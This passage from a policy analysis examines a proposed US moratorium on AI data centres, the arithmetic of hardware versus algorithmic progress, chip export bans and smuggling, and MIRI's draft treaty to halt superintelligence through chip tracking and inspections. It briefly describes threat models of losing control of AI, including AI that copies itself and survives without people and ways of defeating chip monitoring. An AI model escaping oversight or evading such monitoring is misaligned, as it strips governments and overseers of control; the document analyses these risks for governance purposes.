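A freeze in the United States would therefore stop roughly three-quarters of the growth in AI hardware, at least until companies found somewhere else to build. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has been rising fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Frontier training has grown faster than chip sales partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the chips.

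### How fast AI would improve without new hardware

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. A method that halves the calculations needed has much the same effect as twice as many chips. If a developer's computing power grows by a factor of *h* each year, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of *a* each year, its effective computing power grows by a factor of *h* × *a* each year.

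Each doubling of effective compute has tended to bring a similar improvement, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of that growth, which is ln *h* + ln *a*. If hardware stops growing, only ln *a* is left. The share of the old pace that survives a freeze is therefore

ln *a* / (ln *h* + ln *a*).

If hardware grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, AI keeps 44% of its pace, and a year's progress takes about 27 months. If methods improve tenfold, it keeps 62%, and a year's progress takes about 19 months. The table gives the result for other values.

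| Yearly gain from methods (*a*) | Hardware grows 2.5-fold | Hardware grows fourfold | Hardware grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 44% | 41% |
| 10 | 72% | 62% | 59% |
| 60 | 82% | 75% | 72% |

The value of *a* is therefore the main uncertainty, and published estimates vary widely, with *The Closing Window* citing a range from 3 to 60. The low end comes from work by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3, based on the falling price of running models on standard tests, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes how closely the three agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured the computing power needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* measured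 the price of using one.

The high end comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compares models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability, it finds the model that reached that level with the least training compute, and it concludes that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This measures how little compute a developer needs to match what others have already done. A follower can learn from the leader's published work and even train on the leader's output, so the figure probably overstates how fast better methods advance the frontier. It is a better guide to how soon other companies could match today's best models.

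According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The article also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. During a freeze, companies could still pay experts to write and check training examples without building data centres, but generating data with AI models takes compute.

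The forecast *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the yearly gain from software at 6.3 times and the growth in compute at 4.5 times, which makes software responsible for 55% of progress.

With hardware growing fourfold a year, a two-year freeze would set AI back about 13 months if *a* is 3, nine months if it is 10, and six months if it is 60.

### Why the real slowdown could be larger or smaller

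The calculation assumes that progress in methods doesn't depend on chips, but researchers find better methods by running experiments. They usually test an idea on a small model and then on larger ones, because some improvements disappear with scale. With the number of chips fixed, these experiments would compete for computing time with paying customers and the training of the next model. If the yearly gain from methods fell from threefold to twofold as a result, AI would keep only 28% of its pace.

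Developers could offset some of the slowdown by training on chips that now serve advertising, social media and smaller firms, because a freeze would make chips scarce enough that some owners would sell or rent theirs. This would help only once. Quadrupling the number of chips a developer trains on would equal about ten months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, and then the developer would run out of spare chips.

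The size of that reserve depends on when a freeze begins. The top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and their growth would then depend on how many chips factories make. A freeze in 2029 would probably take less time to slow frontier AI than the same freeze in 2026, because fewer chips would be left to shift.

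AI also does part of the research now. Developers need a very large cluster to train a frontier model but only a few GPUs to run one copy of it, so a frozen stock of chips could still run many copies doing research. *The Closing Window* warns that models able to automate AI research could improve methods quickly without any large training run. If automated research raised *a* from 3 to 10 during a freeze, AI progress would keep 93% of its old pace instead of 44%. These copies would also need chips for their experiments, which would limit the gain, but nobody knows by how much.

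In the first year or two, the shift of existing chips would probably matter more than the shortage of chips for experiments. At a reasonable guess, a well-enforced freeze would at first slow AI progress to between half and three-quarters of its present pace. Progress would later slow further unless AI had taken over much of the research.

### Building abroad

All these estimates assume that hardware stops growing everywhere, but Singapore's pause helped push data centres into Malaysia. AI companies have far more money at stake, and without an export ban they could send the same chips to Canada or the Gulf, losing only the time it takes to build data centres there.

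The bill tries to prevent this by requiring the commerce secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American freeze. No country is close to having all of these laws, so the export ban would apply to Britain and Japan as well as China. It would also stop American companies from sending chips to their own sites abroad. The export ban would outlast the freeze, because it depends on other countries' laws.

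If the bill froze construction at home and blocked exports, Nvidia would have almost no legal buyers for its data-centre chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips, so the export ban would work only if the United States could control shipments from Taiwan to other countries. Officials already claim that power over many chips that depend on American technology, but the bill would use it against close allies, which might resist.

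Epoch AI estimates that, despite existing controls on sales to China, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

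Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, Chinese companies could generally use chips in data centres outside China without breaking US rules. The Commerce Department issued a rule against some of this only on 16 November 2026. The moratorium bill covers hardware but not the sale of computing time, so American developers could rent whatever chips were already abroad, though that supply would stop growing under a working export ban.

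### Other countries' chips

China is the only rival with a large chip industry of its own, and that industry is far behind. According to Epoch AI, the electronics company Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

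ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those Chinese firms rent abroad. Two separate methods gave nearly the same number, though ChinaTalk trusts it only to within a factor of ten. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A freeze would change that comparison, because Huawei's share looks tiny next to Nvidia's fast-growing output. If Nvidia lost its customers, Huawei would be one of the few companies still adding AI compute. Since 2022 the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year while America's did not grow, China would catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because much of China's growth has come from foreign chips that the export ban would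 make harder to get.

Few outsiders would know how far China had got. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left Chinese projects out of a chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because they had too little information about them. Congress would have to decide whether to keep the freeze without knowing how much of the US lead remained.

### Britain's bans on exporting machinery

In the late 18th century Britain's cotton mills were the most advanced in the world, and Parliament tried to keep the technology at home by banning the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), drawing on a study by the historian David Jeremy, reports that people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and that by the 1840s the government had given up the policy as futile. The best-known emigrant, Samuel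 Slater, memorised the design of the machines, left England in 1789 and rebuilt them in Rhode Island.

Erdil and Besiroglu find no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay earlier technologies with comparably large economic effects. They expect limits on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of bombs without stopping it. They think it unlikely, though possible, that regulation could hold economic growth to its historical rate for several decades. They are not neutral, since they later helped to found a company that aims to automate work. Even if they are right about decades, a freeze meant to last a few years could still achieve its aim.

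An AI chip is also much harder to copy than a spinning machine. A good mechanic could build Slater's machines in a workshop, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and new ways of making them have taken decades to mature. Chips already in use are easier to smuggle, as the trade with China shows. But smuggling them does not add to the world's supply, whereas every British machine that reached America could serve as a pattern for more.

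AI methods are much more like Slater's knowledge. Researchers publish them, discuss them and take them to new jobs, and the bill restricts none of this. *The Closing Window* argues that a government that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would need some limits on research as well as on chips.

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 GPUs to train the best model of the day. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally good model five years later on about 400. At tenfold a year, one GPU would be enough, though that rate is unlikely to last five years. A permanent freeze on large data centres would therefore do less each year to keep a given capability out of reach, but it would still limit how far beyond that level the largest developers could go.

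### Time to legislate

Sanders argues that "Congress is way behind where it should be" in understanding AI, and that a moratorium would give it time to make the technology safe and protect workers. By some of the estimates above, a two-year freeze would delay AI progress by perhaps six to 13 months, or less if companies shift many chips to training. The delay would be valuable only if Congress used it, and Congress has yet to pass a general law on AI safety.

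The better argument for the bill is that it would give Congress leverage over AI companies. They now benefit when Congress does nothing, because they can keep building. A freeze that lasted until Congress passed a law would give them a reason to help pass one. Pallone's threat uses the same logic without an actual halt, though companies may doubt it while Trump can veto the bill.

Companies that own a lot of compute could charge more for it during a freeze, as owners of existing data centres in Oregon may do under that state's pause. The five companies that own 71% of AI compute might not push hard to end a freeze that kept out competitors. Chip makers and developers who rent compute would have the strongest reasons to want a deal, because chip makers would lose most of their sales at once and renters would pay the higher prices. But Congress would also need the votes of members who represent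 the chip makers' workers and shareholders.

### The lost lead and the safety gain

Most members of both parties have rejected a moratorium. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agrees with the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Based on the figures above, a short freeze with a working export ban would shrink America's lead in compute without ending it. A freeze of several years could end it, particularly if China bought or built more chips than Washington expected.

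The bill quotes two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who said in 2026 that they would support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in. The export ban does not meet that condition. It would deny other countries American chips, but it would not stop China from training on the chips it has, and nobody would inspect the results.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says a moratorium would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and raise prices (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). It lists online shopping, banking and telehealth among the services at risk. Much of that could continue in smaller or less dense buildings, which the bill allows. But large cloud companies increasingly put AI chips and ordinary servers on the same campus, and the bill would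 stop work on the whole site.

Critics who care about safety object instead that a freeze would not make any model safer. Developers could train a dangerous model on the chips they already have, then run it on a few of them. Progress would also depend more on methods, which are harder for regulators to monitor than buildings. When the freeze ended, companies would combine several years of better methods with a surge of new hardware. If methods became three times as efficient each year, each new chip would do the work of nine after two years, and AI could then advance faster than it would have without the freeze.

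The size of that jump would depend on what chip makers did during the freeze. If they cut production because they had few customers, they would need years to rebuild it, and the delay would outlast the freeze. If they stockpiled chips in the hope of an early repeal, companies could install them within months of the buildings being ready. The laws that would end the freeze are meant to deal with this jump by requiring the government to approve AI products before their release. If a later Congress repealed the freeze without passing those laws, the new hardware would arrive without that requirement in place.

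## A proposed international limit on AI chips and training

The federal bill would stop companies from building AI data centres but let them train models of any size in the ones they already have. Some people who want AI development halted would instead keep most data centres open and have governments jointly control how companies use the chips inside them. One of the most detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025.

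MIRI is a non-profit that works to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Its researchers think extinction is the most likely result if companies use today's methods to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty they propose would block such systems until scientists know how to control them, which could take decades.

The United States and China would form the treaty's Executive Council, and other powerful states might join it later. Every council decision would need both countries' consent, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that did the daily work. In an emergency the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

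### What the draft agreement would require

The treaty would cap the number of calculations used to train a model. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors see the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
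| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |

Frontier models take around 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the ban would start at about a hundredth of that. By mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The technical body could exempt projects it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical software.

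Other proposals would allow much larger models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds four that would ban training above a specific number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two others, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set it at 10²⁷. Those two would let a licensed company use ten times as many calculations as today's frontier models take. The thousandfold range in the limits reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

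MIRI's draft also requires governments to gather AI chips into places that inspectors can visit. Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of exactly 16 could perform 10²² calculations in about a week, so a small laboratory could do modest work without permission. Reaching the forbidden level of 10²⁴ would take it an impractical two years. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, since the larger sites might first need more space and power.

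Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to non-members. The rules for chip-making machines are stricter, and each sale would need the consent of both the United States and China. This is because a country might join the treaty, build factories and then leave, and those factories could keep making chips long after the few years that any one chip stays useful.

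Inspectors would check what the chips at registered sites were doing. If they could not be sure that a site was obeying the rules, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also restricts research, because a cap on calculations becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years developers could match today's frontier models without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on faster chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Each country would also have to punish its citizens for forbidden research.

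Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. That is few enough to keep track of, though millions of people know the basics of the field. The draft cites the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may accept limits on their own work. But the pause before that meeting was narrow and brief, while the proposed limits would cover much of a profitable field for years.

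A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, much as Russia's veto shielded Syria. Each could still watch the other with spies and satellites, which the draft forbids members to interfere with.

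If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a site where it had credible evidence of work on superintelligence, even in a country outside the treaty. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The draft lists the June 2025 strikes on Iran among its precedents, although inspectors could no longer monitor Iran's uranium as a result.

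A country could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it then worked towards superintelligence. These terms would make it harder to follow North Korea's example, but would also make some governments reluctant to join.

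### Why companies could keep running existing models

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running one takes only a few. Inspectors can watch the large sites much more easily than all the small ones. With 2025 methods, chips also need much faster connections for training than for inference, so a fairly simple way to restrict a site is to link its chips with slow cables. The chips can then answer users' requests but cannot train a large model together.

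Allowing inference also makes the treaty easier to accept. Hospitals, companies and armies could keep the AI they already use, and member countries could keep buying chips.

This arrangement depends on existing models being safe enough to leave running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they were, because it was not clear that models could do much of the research that might lead to superintelligence. Since then, AI companies have used their models more and more to build the next ones. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If models can do much of the research, banning people from doing it would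 achieve much less. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, including at small sites that the draft leaves alone.

### The few companies that make AI chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's AI chips. Most AI chips are made with one generation of its technology, which probably only two or three plants can use. Printing the circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it in quantity. TSMC also dominates the step that joins the memory to the processor.

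A treaty could begin with a handful of factories, as the ozone treaty began with about 20 makers of CFCs. Inspectors could easily tell AI chips from those in phones, partly by their large memory, so monitoring need not burden the rest of the electronics industry. If tracking failed, governments could stop production of AI chips. A secret factory is unlikely for now, because plants that make such chips are among the most complex ever built.

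China is a partial exception, since Huawei makes its own AI chips, though far fewer than Nvidia sells. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem, because China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

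### What governments may lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Chips are spreading to more countries, both legally and through smuggling. Most computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere matters more than their share. If enough chips escaped monitoring to train a dangerous model, inspecting 95% of the world's supply would not prevent it.

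Better training methods would also weaken any cap on calculations. A company that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Developers make many copies during training, and even the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the company published the model, nobody could withdraw it.

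Barnett sorts these changes by how easily governments could undo them.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Chips that officials can no longer trace | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips |
| New kinds of AI that need far less computing power | Chip factories in many countries | Political influence of AI companies |
| Dangerous models that someone has trained or released | Training across scattered sites | Refusal to accept foreign inspectors |
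| AI that can copy itself and survive without people | Research that escapes control | Unwillingness to punish violations |
| | Public dependence on AI, and a world with more rival powers | |

The left-hand column is the most convincing part of the argument, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. The obstacles that prevent a treaty today, such as Washington's and Beijing's distrust of foreign inspectors, are mostly in the right-hand column. Barnett worries that leaders might change their minds after something in the left-hand column had made it too late for a treaty.

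Nobody knows when that point will come. Barnett admits that researchers cannot say how many untracked chips are too many, or test whether a model is good enough at research to produce a dangerous successor. The paper therefore recommends steps that would cost little now. Governments could require new chips to report their location and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could limit exports of chip-making machines to countries likely to accept inspection and make developers report what their models can do. American and Chinese officials could tell each other where their large data centres are.

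These measures would also help governments that want only to slow AI or make companies follow safety rules, because officials would still need to know who was training what, and where. They would be less useful to governments that preferred to let injured people sue AI companies.

### Ways of checking that countries comply

Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival. They sort the methods in the eight proposals into three kinds.

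| Task | Methods | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure registered sites obey the rules | Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, controls built into chips, repeating part of the declared work | Seven proposals include inspectors |
| Make sure new chips go to registered sites | Factory inspections, export controls, sales and financial records, a register of where chips are | Seven include a register |
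| Find chips that nobody has declared | Satellites, electricity records, intelligence, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | Six include satellites |

Inspectors and cameras, which already monitor nuclear sites, are ready to use. Controls built into chips could let companies prove remotely that they were obeying the rules, but Scher and colleagues think versions able to resist a hostile government are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

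Finding undeclared chips is the hardest of the three tasks, and a determined government could probably evade some of the monitoring. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It used public information, so governments with access to sales records could trace more. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large sites accounts for only 15% of the total.

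The survey covers only technical feasibility. It does not cover whether American courts would allow the searches, how the United States and China would check each other's police work, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation, as they did in North Korea.

### Objections and replies

The country that leads in AI has the most to lose from a halt. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A few weeks earlier he had asked American companies not to slow down (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they argue that a lead is worth nothing if the winner cannot control what it builds, and that the lead is short anyway. They estimated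 in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

That reply persuades only leaders who already believe that superintelligence could escape control. A president who expects it to obey orders has a strong reason to build it first. Argentina and Brazil accepted mutual inspection partly because neither expected a bomb to make it much safer, but the American and Chinese governments do not think AI would add so little to their security.

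Armies are also unlikely to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres. *The Closing Window* lists military data centres and secret government research as serious obstacles, and adds that some states might stockpile chips if they expected a treaty. The draft would let inspectors rely more on automated checks at sensitive sites and less on visits. Barnett also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. That precedent is only partly useful, because those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, while AI inspectors would need to know what a military computer was calculating, which may be secret.

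A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier paper by Barnett and Scher, lists slower benefits among the drawbacks of a halt. The draft treaty acknowledges losses for industry and financial markets, but says people would keep today's models and could still develop AI for particular purposes such as medicine. That would preserve much of the value, but some discoveries may come only from more capable general models, which the treaty would forbid. Patients who might have benefited from those discoveries would be among those who lose out.

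Critics also worry that two governments, one of them a one-party state, would control the most important limits, monitor researchers and decide who could make chips. Scher and colleagues answer that without a halt a single company might build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They conclude that the current course poses a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. But in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published six months earlier, Barnett and Scher rated both a halt and the present light regulation "mid" for the risk of a lasting bad regime. They rated a halt safer than light regulation on loss of control, misuse and war.

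Many people doubt that the danger justifies any of this. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% said that if AI came to outperform people at every task, the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction would be 10% or more. Most put it lower. The draft's defenders reply that even a 10% chance is far above what regulators accept from a nuclear plant. But regulators can base their estimates partly on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while the figures for AI are opinions about something that has never happened. The Straits Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute considers it possible that humans will lose control of AI but remains "highly uncertain".

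The experts' opinions still matter, because they know the technology and nobody can collect failure rates for an event that would happen once. But a treaty that permits air strikes requires more agreement about the risk than experts have now. MIRI's researchers seem to recognise this, since they propose reaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint statements and shared information, then commit to limits and test ways of checking them, and only later ban large training runs.

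### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have agreed on principles for AI but not on limits to chips or training. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park promising to work together on AI's dangers. The meeting did not aim to produce binding rules, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 are also non-binding. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never mention competition or a race. Governments may have accepted this friendly wording easily because it required so little of them.

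The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways to test advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. MIRI's plan has six stages, with a direct line between officials in the second and a ban on large training runs in the fourth.

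Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be ready for the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. None of these would cap training or count chips, though independent checks on developers could later help governments enforce a stricter agreement. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

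Burnham needs support from Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's government-funded AI institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year.
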